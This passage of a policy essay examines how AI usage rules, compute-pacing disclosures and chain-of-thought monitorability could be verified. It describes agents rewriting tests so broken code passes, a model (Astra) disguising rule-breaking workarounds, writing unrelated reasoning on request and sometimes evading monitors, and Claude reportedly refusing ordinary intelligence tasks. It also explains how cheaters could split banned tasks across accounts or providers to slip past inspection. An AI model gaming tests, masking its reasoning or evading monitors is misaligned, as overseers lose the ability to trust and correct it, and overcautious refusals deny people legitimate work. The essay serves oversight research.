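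This advantage mostly disappears with a general-purpose assistant. Tamkin and colleagues found thousands of kinds of task in a million Claude conversations, from debugging software to running fantasy games. A list of permitted uses that covered them all would need broad entries such as "programming help", which would also cover the thief's request. An entry for "authorised security testing" would be narrower, but the inspector would again have to establish the user's purpose. Lists of permitted uses therefore suit specialised deployments. A rule for a public chatbot will probably have to list banned uses instead, in which case the inspector will miss some violations.

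### A task in pieces

Some banned tasks consist of requests that are harmless individually. Clio once revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so an inspector who saw only one would have been right to pass it. But Anthropic's investigators found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed the accounts.

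Sampling makes this problem worse. Suppose a banned task takes 20 requests, all from one account, and a verifier has to see at least five of them together to recognise it. A verifier who samples 1 per cent of all records has less than a two in a million chance of drawing five or more. Sampling 1 per cent of accounts and reading everything in them gives a one in a hundred chance of seeing the whole task. If there are 300 such tasks, each on a different account, the chance of recognising at least one is 95 per cent when sampling accounts and about 0.04 per cent when sampling individual records.

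The cheater can remove this advantage by sending each request from a different account, because sampling accounts is then the same as sampling records. Clio can still connect the requests if they are similar, because it compares all the conversations in a run, whoever sent them. It will probably group hundreds of versions of one fraudulent letter, but it may not connect the steps of a break-in, which may have little in common. Tamkin and colleagues add that a user could divide the requests among different models. If different companies run those models, no single provider has all the requests.

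Accounts are even weaker evidence when the verifier suspects the provider itself. A government running an influence campaign in its own data centre could give every request a new account number in the manifest. The network tap would confirm that the requests and replies were genuine, but not that the accounts belonged to different people. To check the accounts, the verifier would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as payments from customers it could contact.

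Inspecting by account is also worse for privacy. A 1 per cent sample of accounts exposes about as much text to the inspector as a 1 per cent sample of records, but it reveals the full history of one user in a hundred rather than roughly one message in a hundred from each user. Someone's questions about their health, debts and job can identify them even if their name never appears. Even in Cankaya's auditing environment, this history would pass through a computer that the verifier controls, and leaking it would harm that person much more than leaking a single message.

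To limit the exposure, the parties could have a program summarise every conversation, as Clio does, and pass an account's full history to an inspector agent only if the summaries suggested a banned task. The agent would read far fewer histories, but its detection rate would depend on the summaries. When Tamkin's reviewers found a mistake in a summary, it had usually left out some topics from a long conversation. A cheater might exploit this by hiding a request in a long conversation about something else, although the summaries tended to keep the most harmful request.

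### Records that nobody keeps

Anthropic doesn't keep data from some business customers, which have zero-retention agreements. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Clio's safety runs include some traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude, but exclude trusted organisations with these agreements. The 2026 research pilot excluded all business customers. Public findings about how people use Claude therefore come mainly from individual users, though an organisation could just as well be responsible for a large-scale banned use.

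Zero retention is incompatible with Cankaya's design as it stands, which requires the provider to keep its traffic or be able to reproduce it. A provider can recreate a reply by rerunning the model on the customer's request, but not if it has deleted the request too. If the verifier drew the hash of that traffic for a challenge, the provider would have nothing to submit and would fail. If the agreement excused such failures, a cheating provider could claim that its banned work belonged to a zero-retention customer.

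One solution is for customers to keep the records themselves and supply them when the verifier draws the matching hashes. This preserves the agreement between customer and provider, but an inspection would depend on the cooperation of companies that may be in other countries and have signed no treaty.

Alternatively, the provider could run the inspection software on each request as it arrives, then delete the text and keep only the hash and the verdict. Classifiers that check messages before delivery are already fast enough for this, but an agent that takes an hour is not. The verifier could no longer re-inspect old records with better software or check that the verdict was right.

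A short holding period would preserve part of that check. The provider could keep everything for, say, a day while the verifier drew its sample and the auditing environment examined it, then delete the rest. The verifier still couldn't go back to the deleted data years later, and customers who had paid for zero retention would have to accept a day's storage.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Classified work is also hard to check, because the party that wants to limit how a model is used may not be allowed to see any of the records. Anthropic was in this situation during its 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated the company a supply-chain risk,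 a label for businesses that might expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage.

The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sued on 9 March, considers AI models too unreliable for autonomous weapons and believes domestic surveillance violates rights. The Pentagon argues that private companies should not be able to constrain military action.

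On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled the designation illegal. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, the government had argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into its technology after deployment, but Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems. This finding helped Anthropic's case, but it suggests that the company had no independent way to see what those models were doing. Its limits on use depended on the contract and whatever refusals it had trained into Claude. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learnt of it only from an official or a leak.

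The Pentagon could read its own records and knew the orders and legal authority behind each task, but it could not be sure in advance what Claude would refuse to do. According to the Daily Record, the Justice Department told the court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon uncertain about how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations.

There was some evidence for this concern. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, says that according to the record in a second case, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. If these were ordinary intelligence tasks, Claude made much the same mistake as the classifiers that flagged Dungeons & Dragons: it reacted to alarming content even though the purpose was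 acceptable.

The second case concerned a separate order that excluded Claude from the department's supply chain. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order under a broader statute, which doesn't require malicious intent by the supplier. PJ Media reports that the majority considered it a legitimate security concern that Claude might not perform a lawful task. Lin's ruling on the other designation appeared to remain in force.

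An inspector would have needed more than access to every record to check either side's preferred rule. A surveillance programme might consist of requests to match names across files or summarise batches of messages, which analysts also make for other reasons. To identify such a programme, the inspector would have had to see the scale of the work across many accounts and find out whether the people in the files were Americans. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on whether a person makes the decision to fire after the model replies. The Pentagon's rule also requires outside evidence, because whether a search is legal may depend on a warrant that the request doesn't mention.

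Anthropic could use an auditing environment inside a classified network to check some narrower questions, with the department as the prover and Anthropic as the verifier. But a department that objects to a supplier's control over its systems is unlikely to allow that supplier's inspection software. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be a more plausible verifier, since it could have staff with security clearances and ask for the warrants and orders missing from the records. Anthropic would then have to trust another part of the same government to report a violation.

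## Checking what research computing is for

A developer's own research can be as hard to sort by purpose as the Pentagon's requests. Suppose an engineer trains two small models on different mixtures of data and compares them. She might want to make the company's next model better at programming, or to learn which data make a model deceive its users. The training code might be identical in both cases.

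Several proposals for slowing AI development depend on knowing what each computing job is for. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. One way to control it is to limit the computing that companies use to make models more capable, and let them use the rest for customers or safety research. Somebody then has to decide which experiments count towards the limit.

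### From a log to a published share

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log its computing, sort it by purpose and publish the share used for each purpose. An outside auditor would then check those shares. Larsen and Dean (2026) say on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, that they published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

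The log would cover all the company's computing, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). An entry for a research job would name its owner and include the code and datasets. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that the job started. An entry for inference would give the account, the model and the number of tokens, plus a transcript unless a zero-retention agreement applied. Entries for customer traffic would also record whether the text was later used in training.

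The company would measure its different chips in a common unit, then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities computing as computing with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these.

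Every two weeks, perhaps, the company would publish a breakdown like the ones below. The figures are illustrations, not measurements of a real company.

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
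| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |
| Total counted as capabilities | 66% | 20% |

The company would also describe its methods, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers. They want to move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting, because executives who could be punished for a false figure would have a reason to check it themselves.

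Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI systems rapidly accelerates. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare a more durable policy.

### Three jobs on the border

Under the definition, research counts as non-capabilities work if its effect on capabilities is "minimal", and the company's own inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" effect, so a job with a small effect could fall on either side. Dean and Larsen accept that there are many edge cases, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with computing it labels as something else.

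Suppose a safety team tests several saved versions of an unfinished model to see whether they help with chemical weapons. The results also show that one version follows complicated instructions better, so another team continues training from it. The evaluation looked like safety work when it ran, but it affected capabilities because of that later decision. The log would connect a job to any jobs it started, but might not show that someone had read the results and changed a training plan. To classify the evaluation properly, an auditor would need to see that plan or talk to the people who made it.

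A safety method can also improve performance directly. Training a model to check its claims against a source might make it mislead users less often and answer more questions correctly. If any research that improves performance counts as capabilities research, this work uses up the company's capabilities allowance, and a team under a tight cap might drop it in favour of safety work with no commercial value. If research is classified only by its main purpose, the company can call many improvements to its products safety research.

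Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that covers too much to one that covers too little, because they consider it much worse to exempt work that speeds up AI progress than to include work that doesn't. They worry less about how the definition treats activities that need little computing. This keeps the task of classifying activities manageable, although a small experiment can occasionally produce a valuable idea.

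Customer traffic is hard to classify because a company may train on it later. A company might answer a programming question in June, report the computing as customer service, and use the conversation to train a model in September. Dean and Larsen count such traffic as capabilities work, so the company would have to correct its June figures or count the traffic when training began. Traffic that it had saved but not yet used would remain outside the total. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies agree not to train on customer data, which would be simpler for an auditor to check.

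Whether a company complies can depend on these choices. The company with pacing in the table, for example, spends 30 per cent of its computing on research of all kinds. Suppose 15 per cent is plainly capabilities research, 2 per cent goes to the evaluation, 3 per cent to the safety method and 10 per cent to research with no effect on capabilities. The customer traffic used for training takes another 1 per cent.

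| What counts as capabilities work | Reported share |
|---|---|
| Only jobs whose main purpose is capabilities | 15% |
| The same, plus one-fifth of the three borderline jobs | 16.2% |
| Every job with any effect on capabilities | 21% |
| All internal research | 30% |
| Everything except idle chips | 93% |

The company would comply with a 20 per cent cap under the first two definitions and exceed it under the other three. The one-fifth in the second row comes from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which assumed that devoting 25 per cent of computing to safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 per cent to capabilities research. Counting work in proportion to its effect is probably the fairest method, but estimating the effect of each job is harder than choosing a label for it.

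Definitions also matter more once a company has moved its computing. In the example without pacing, research outside capabilities takes 4 per cent, so relabelling all of it would raise the total from 66 to 70 per cent. With pacing, relabelling it would raise the total from 20 to 31 per cent.

### What an error of 6 per cent would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their diagram marks five kinds of attack at the logging stage and two at the sorting stage. They are particularly worried about a company using outside computing or misclassifying capabilities work, because either can happen without anyone lying. For example, staff who need to meet a target may choose the more convenient label.

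They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under significant pressure to cheat. This estimate for a proposed audit rests on their argument about how well those measures would work, not on a measured error rate. Auditors could measure the error rate by testing the reviewers on jobs with known labels.

The consequences also depend on whether the 6 per cent error is relative or in percentage points. If a company reports that it has met a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work, a relative error of 6 per cent would mean a true share of at most 15.9 per cent. An error of six percentage points would allow 21 per cent, which is two-fifths more than the cap permits.

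Better judgement about purpose can't reveal hidden computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats that as a separate part of the auditor's task. For the computing that the auditor can see, a fairly small sample can be informative. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their computing, so that the largest projects are the most likely to appear. If all 30 are genuine, readers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 9.5 per cent of non-capabilities computing is mislabelled. For the company with pacing, whose other research takes 11 per cent of the total, that is only about one per cent of all its computing. However, readers would have only a description of each project, which the company may have written.

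A larger sample wouldn't help if reviewers disagreed about what the labels mean. Two teams could read the same code, agree on every fact about the safety method, and still classify it differently. If they disagreed about a tenth of the computing, a 6 per cent error rate would have no clear meaning, because there would be no correct answer to measure it against. Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way, even when they disagree about how useful an activity is for capabilities. Auditors could test the definition before any cap took effect by having separate teams classify the same month of logs.

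### When a company's own models do the rating

Anthropic already uses its own models to rate how automated its research is, but not what the research is for. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures cover work that Anthropic labels AL4, which Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic cautions that its own models made the ratings.

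The index shows that a company can have AI systems rate its research and publish a single figure. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could rely on such a figure to enforce a cap. Like an inspector agent, the rating model might be biased towards its maker. Changing the rating model between reports could also change the figure even if the work stayed the same. A cap on capabilities research would give the company another reason to prefer a lenient rating model. Rating a sample of the same jobs with another company's model would help.

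Ratings of purpose would also become harder to check as Claude led more of the work. A human researcher can tell an auditor why she started an experiment, but if an agent started it as one step in a long assignment, the auditor would have to work out the purpose from the agent's instructions and transcript. This is one reason the links in Dean and Larsen's log are important.

### Rules that need less judgement

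The AI Futures Project doubted in August that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their own work and most research is probably a mixture of the two. It proposed reserving at least 70 per cent of computing for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and requiring companies to publish the code and results of the safety research. An auditor would then mainly check that companies had published. A company that used this computing for capabilities research would pay the full cost, while its competitors would share the benefit of the published results.

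But the rule might make safety research less useful, since a company wouldn't want to test its best unreleased methods if it had to publish them. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, but deciding on them would require some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities.

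A blunter alternative is a hard limit on all internal research computing, which *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends as the first of several restrictions. The auditor would only have to distinguish research from serving customers, but safety teams would compete with everyone else for the same chips. Westover and Sheffield point out that counting all of a company's work would be simpler still. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining computing for safety, and because giving the public access to models spreads information about what the models can do. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

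Outsiders can partly check the total research computing a company discloses. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the computing that five leading developers use for research and for inference. A large gap between the estimate and a company's disclosure would be worth investigating. But an estimate of total research computing can't show how much of it went to safety.

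Regulators could also measure results instead of purposes. According to the newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures showing how its models' perplexity improved over successive rounds of pretraining, and has proposed using them to measure pacing. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts, so lower is better. No one would need to classify experiments to calculate perplexity, but it wouldn't capture improvements from later training.

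The AI Futures Project objects more broadly to fixed shares because it calculates that they would slow progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, when the extra time is less valuable. It would prefer a limit on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, though it concedes that such assessments are subjective and open to political abuse. It expects corruption to be easier to catch under a computing limit, which is more clear-cut. A minimum share for serving customers is clear-cut, but a cap is much less so if it depends on whether an evaluation or a safety method counts as capabilities research.

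### What the Institute for Progress recommends

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is more cautious about slowing AI down. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but says the effects on capabilities and the possible risks are less well understood. IFP would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, and only then, policy would encourage it to move resources from those activities to customer service, new applications or research that makes automation safer.

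That would restrict less research than a general cap on capabilities work. But reviewers would have to identify the dangerous activities within capabilities research, which requires finer judgement than separating capabilities research from other research.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out how the United States could prepare without committing itself to a slowdown. They want companies to disclose more about the science of AI progress, how well AI can automate particular research tasks, and how far each company has automated its own research. They would keep this disclosure voluntary and ask employees and industry bodies to press for it. Publishing the shares that Dean and Larsen want to place under legal liability would probably be voluntary too.

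Fist and colleagues do ask Congress to require transparency about some other information, namely how companies manage the risks of automated research, how they report incidents and how they intend their models to behave. They also ask Congress to protect whistleblowers, who may be especially useful for checking purpose, because a colleague often knows why a team ran an experiment even if the log doesn't record the reason. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how much computing goes to customers, if the penalties for lying were harsh.

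Fist and colleagues also want the government to speed up work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors with extensive access inside companies will be enough within one country, but thinks an international agreement would need hardware such as network taps.

The reporting duties in current bills don't depend on sorting research by purpose. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to give the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California might go further. Governor Gavin Newsom is considering a special legislative session on his AI recommendations, which mention a cap on the speed of automated research, though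 only as a vague possible future action, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*.

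## Checking whether a model's reasoning is readable

When an AI agent starts an experiment on its own, the best evidence of its purpose may be its chain of thought, the text it wrote while deciding what to do. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program faster without breaking any of its tests, and the agent fails and changes the tests so that a broken program passes. If the agent first wrote that it couldn't meet the target and would relax the tests, a monitor (a person or another model that reads the reasoning) could catch the cheating at once. Without that text, the monitor would have to spot a few altered lines among hundreds of legitimate ones.

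The first of Cankaya's illustrative treaty rules would preserve this kind of evidence by requiring models to have a monitorable chain of thought. Cankaya defines this as one that the model needs to do its tasks, and that reflects its goals and actions in a way supervisors can follow almost in real time. Agents would also have to communicate with each other in a readable form.

Such a rule requires three things of a model: its design must force long reasoning through written text, its training must not have rewarded or punished that text for its content, and the text must reflect what actually determines the model's actions. Inspectors could check the design requirement almost exactly by reading code, and they could settle much of the training requirement from code and logs. They can only estimate whether the text is faithful, by testing the model.

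### Why models reason in text

Korbak and colleagues made the best-known case for protecting readable reasoning in a 2025 position paper. They assume that an AI system capable of serious harm will probably need sophisticated planning, which requires working memory to hold intermediate results. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, has to use its chain of thought as that memory when a series of dependent steps is long enough. A model planning something complicated would therefore have to write part of the plan where a monitor can read it. They call this opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile because developers could lose it by changing how they design or train their models.

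The argument applies only to tasks that are hard for the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, cites the paper and concedes that monitors will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning. Relaxing a test may be one such harm. More harms fall into this group as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

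### What passes from one token to the next

A transformer computes each token in a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called a vector, into another, and after the last layer the model picks a token. The model adds that token to the text, then processes the text again from the first layer to produce the next token.

If a model chooses among 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17, bits. An internal vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much. A model that fed this vector, instead of a token, back into its bottom layer could pass on far more at each step, but a monitor would have no text to read. This method is called latent reasoning, and COCONUT, a research system that Meta presented in 2024, uses it.

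A treaty could not simply ban internal state that passes from one token to the next, because ordinary transformers pass on a lot of it. To avoid repeating work, they store some numbers from every layer for every earlier token in the KV cache. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers in each would keep about 2.6 million bits per token, 20 times as much as the vector above.

In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. A chain of reasoning in an 80-layer model can therefore pass through at most 80 layers before the model has to write a token to continue it. COCONUT can also feed the top layer's output back to the bottom layer without writing a token, so its unwritten reasoning can continue for as many steps as the developer allows.

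### Measuring unwritten reasoning

Google DeepMind researchers proposed measuring this with "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of dependent operations that never passes through something readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, makes the definition precise enough to check. For a standard transformer it gives this approximation:

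depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ *h*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *s*⌉ + 17)

Here *h* is the number of values in the internal vector, *s* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, a vector of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80. Sending information back to the bottom adds much more:

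| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with 80 layers | 6,880 |
| The same layers run twice for each token | 13,760 |
| The same layers run ten times for each token | 68,800 |
| Internal vector fed back for 1,000 steps | 6,880,000 |

Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research finds none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. If a treaty set the limit at 34,000, the model in the table could run its layers four times for each token but not five. The parties would have to negotiate the limit, but two inspectors with the same code should then agree on whether a model exceeds it.

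Checking also requires an agreed definition of readable reasoning. Under Redwood Research's definition, the model must first have learned to produce its tokens by imitating material that people understand, such as prose, computer code and images. The developer must not add invented symbols for the model to reason with, feed blends of several words back into it, or retrain it to treat words as a code for its internal numbers. Training also must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers, because they could then lose any meaning people would recognize.

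By this definition, a model whose reasoning turns into gibberish during ordinary training still passes. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants a measure that inspectors can apply before training begins, when a developer can still easily choose another design. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, though people may not be able to understand those tokens.

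The measure has other weaknesses. It counts long sequences of trivial operations, so it gives a high depth to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. Redwood Research attributes that result to its definition, but considers the raised depth of another open model, Kimi-K3, somewhat concerning. Agents that share parts of their KV caches could also communicate without words while barely increasing the depth. An inspector checking Cankaya's version of the rule would therefore have to list everything each agent can read, including memories and messages from other agents.

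### From the code to what ran

The prover would regard its model's architecture as a trade secret, so this check should run in the auditing environment. The inspection software would read the program that runs the model, trace each route by which one step can influence a later one, and calculate the depth. Redwood Research thinks existing consumer AI models can calculate reasonable bounds on the depth when given the details of an architecture. The software would have to disclose only whether the depth exceeds the limit.

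Re-execution then shows whether this program produced the recorded replies. The auditing environment could also rerun a sampled reply by giving the model only the text of the recorded request and chain of thought, without any saved internal state. An ordinary transformer can rebuild its KV cache from that text. If the original run relied on internal memory from an earlier session, the rerun would lack it, and its tokens would probably start to differ from the recorded ones.

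For this check, the whitelist should fix a model's code and settings as well as its weights. In a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each token, the number of loops can be a setting in the program. Huginn, a research model trained with up to 32 loops, could run with 64 after training. A prover could therefore have a model approved at two loops and then run it at twenty, and the fingerprint of its weights would be the same.

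An undeclared loop may leave most tokens unchanged. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* ran informal experiments with Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model, and found that the output was the same after every loop for more than 95 per cent of tokens. Inspectors should therefore compare whole replies. If exactly 95 per cent of tokens matched and the differences were independent, a rerun with the wrong number of loops would have less than a 1 per cent chance of matching a 100-token reply.

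Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a simpler arrangement, in which companies would regularly publish the range of depths across all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company could give each depth as a multiple of a known open model's depth. A third party would verify the figures, perhaps without seeing any architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. This verification might satisfy a domestic regulator, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the employees.

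### The dispute over Astra's design

In early September 2026, The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable.

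Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, disputes such accounts. Reusing layers adds computation before each token but doesn't stop the model from writing out its reasoning, although a model that does more work per token may need to write fewer tokens. The same would be true of a larger ordinary model. OpenAI's published examples of Astra's chains of thought favour Raschka's view.

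According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. This relies on OpenAI's own statements, and some outsiders are not convinced. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* suggests that some looped designs let information from a late loop on one token reach an early loop on the next, which would let it return to the model's early layers without being written out as text. Its author tested OpenAI's models on chains of simple sums without letting them write out their reasoning. Astra handled chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4. The author finds this surprising, given what OpenAI has said about depth, but adds that it proves nothing by itself. An inspector with the code could determine which account of the design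 is right, but nobody can do so by questioning the model.

### What training rewarded

A model that reasons in words may have learnt to write misleading reasoning. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a fixed program, such as a set of software tests, or another language model.

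If the grader reads the chain of thought and deducts points whenever the agent mentions relaxing a test, the agent can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The agent has no direct reason to change its chain of thought if the grader sees only the finished program. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal.

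An inspector would start with the code that prepares each attempt for grading, to see whether it removes the reasoning. It would then look for other places where the reasoning could affect training:

- penalties for length, formatting or switching languages
- filters that discard attempts because of what the model wrote while thinking
- ratings from people who saw the reasoning
- example chains of thought that the developer wrote or selected for the model to imitate

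The logs would have to contain the full text of each attempt, the exact text that each grader received, and the score. The auditing environment can then take a sample of attempts, delete or replace the chain of thought in each, run the grader again, and compare the scores. If the grader never saw the reasoning, the score can't change. To confirm that the logged scores were the ones used in training, the environment could rerun a short stretch of training between two committed versions of the weights.

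Exposure can also be accidental. A developer may train a model in hundreds of environments, each with its own grading code, and a mistake in one could pass the whole transcript to the grader. If 2 of 500 equally used environments had this fault, a random sample of 300 attempts would miss both about 30 per cent of the time. Testing one attempt from each environment would find both if the fault affected every attempt in those environments.

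OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures", where CoT stands for chain of thought. The statement is useful, but an inspector still has to decide what counts as significant and look for indirect pressure, which is harder to find. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid certain phrases in its answers may also begin to avoid them in its reasoning. An inspector can't tell how far this has gone by reading the reward code.

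The parties would also need to decide which pressures to forbid. A penalty for length can remove the sentence that a monitor needs, even though the penalty doesn't depend on the content. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers might one day have good reason to grade the reasoning itself, because rewarding sound steps could make models safer. It recommends a default with exceptions, and an inspector can't check compliance until someone writes the exceptions down.

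### How researchers test whether the text is faithful

The system card uses tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. Once Astra has finished a task, the testers ask a second model, called the monitor, how Astra went about it, and check the reply against the correct answer.

In some tests, testers make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes Astra's answer, the monitor should detect this from the reasoning. In others, testers give Astra a problem with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that can only be solved with certain theorems, and ask the monitor which steps Astra took. In a third kind, they look for a measurable property of the result. For example, they can set a coding task that is impossible within the rules, then check whether Astra broke the rules and whether the monitor detected it.

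The score is roughly the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of violations and clears 95 per cent of innocent cases would score about 0.76, while one that flags everything would score zero. OpenAI repeated the tests with monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both.

A different test, CoT-Control, measures whether a model can shape its reasoning on request. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lower-case letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control how it writes its reasoning probably can't disguise the content either.

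Cankaya's definition suggests a third approach, which is to test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If it can complete a task that way, it doesn't need the text for that task. The text may still describe the model's reasoning accurately, but nothing in the model's design ensures that it does.

### Astra's results

On all these measures, Astra's reasoning is harder to rely on than that of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less. It more often leaves the chain of thought empty or nearly empty, and the shorter text tends to omit the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the difference disappeared when the two models wrote equally long chains of thought.

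Some of Astra's reasoning was still misleading. Adding the patient's opinion to one set of health questions changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on what looked like independent grounds. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more plainly described its own as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a misleading account is just as unhelpful to a monitor when the model didn't plan to mislead.

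Monitors given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on the earlier model, though OpenAI attributes several of these gains to quirks of the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra.

The change on CoT-Control was much larger. These are the results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions about reasoning followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
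| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the testers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. That text would have given a monitor no information about how Astra reached the answer.

Astra can also do far more than earlier models without written reasoning. OpenAI cites evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires in unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to, but that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

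The cause is uncertain. OpenAI observed that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and is quite confident that changes to the architecture were not responsible. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly to the loss of monitorability. Both could be right, because they concern different measurements. The most direct test would be to retrain a similar model without the looped layers, but only OpenAI could do it.

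### Why a score is an estimate

If a monitor catches 90 of 100 test violations, its true detection rate on violations of that kind is probably between 82 and 95 per cent. As with an inspector agent, more tests would narrow this range only for violations like those tested. A model may describe its coding shortcuts openly but give misleading reasons for its medical advice, as Astra's mixed results show. Nobody can list in advance every task a general-purpose model will perform.

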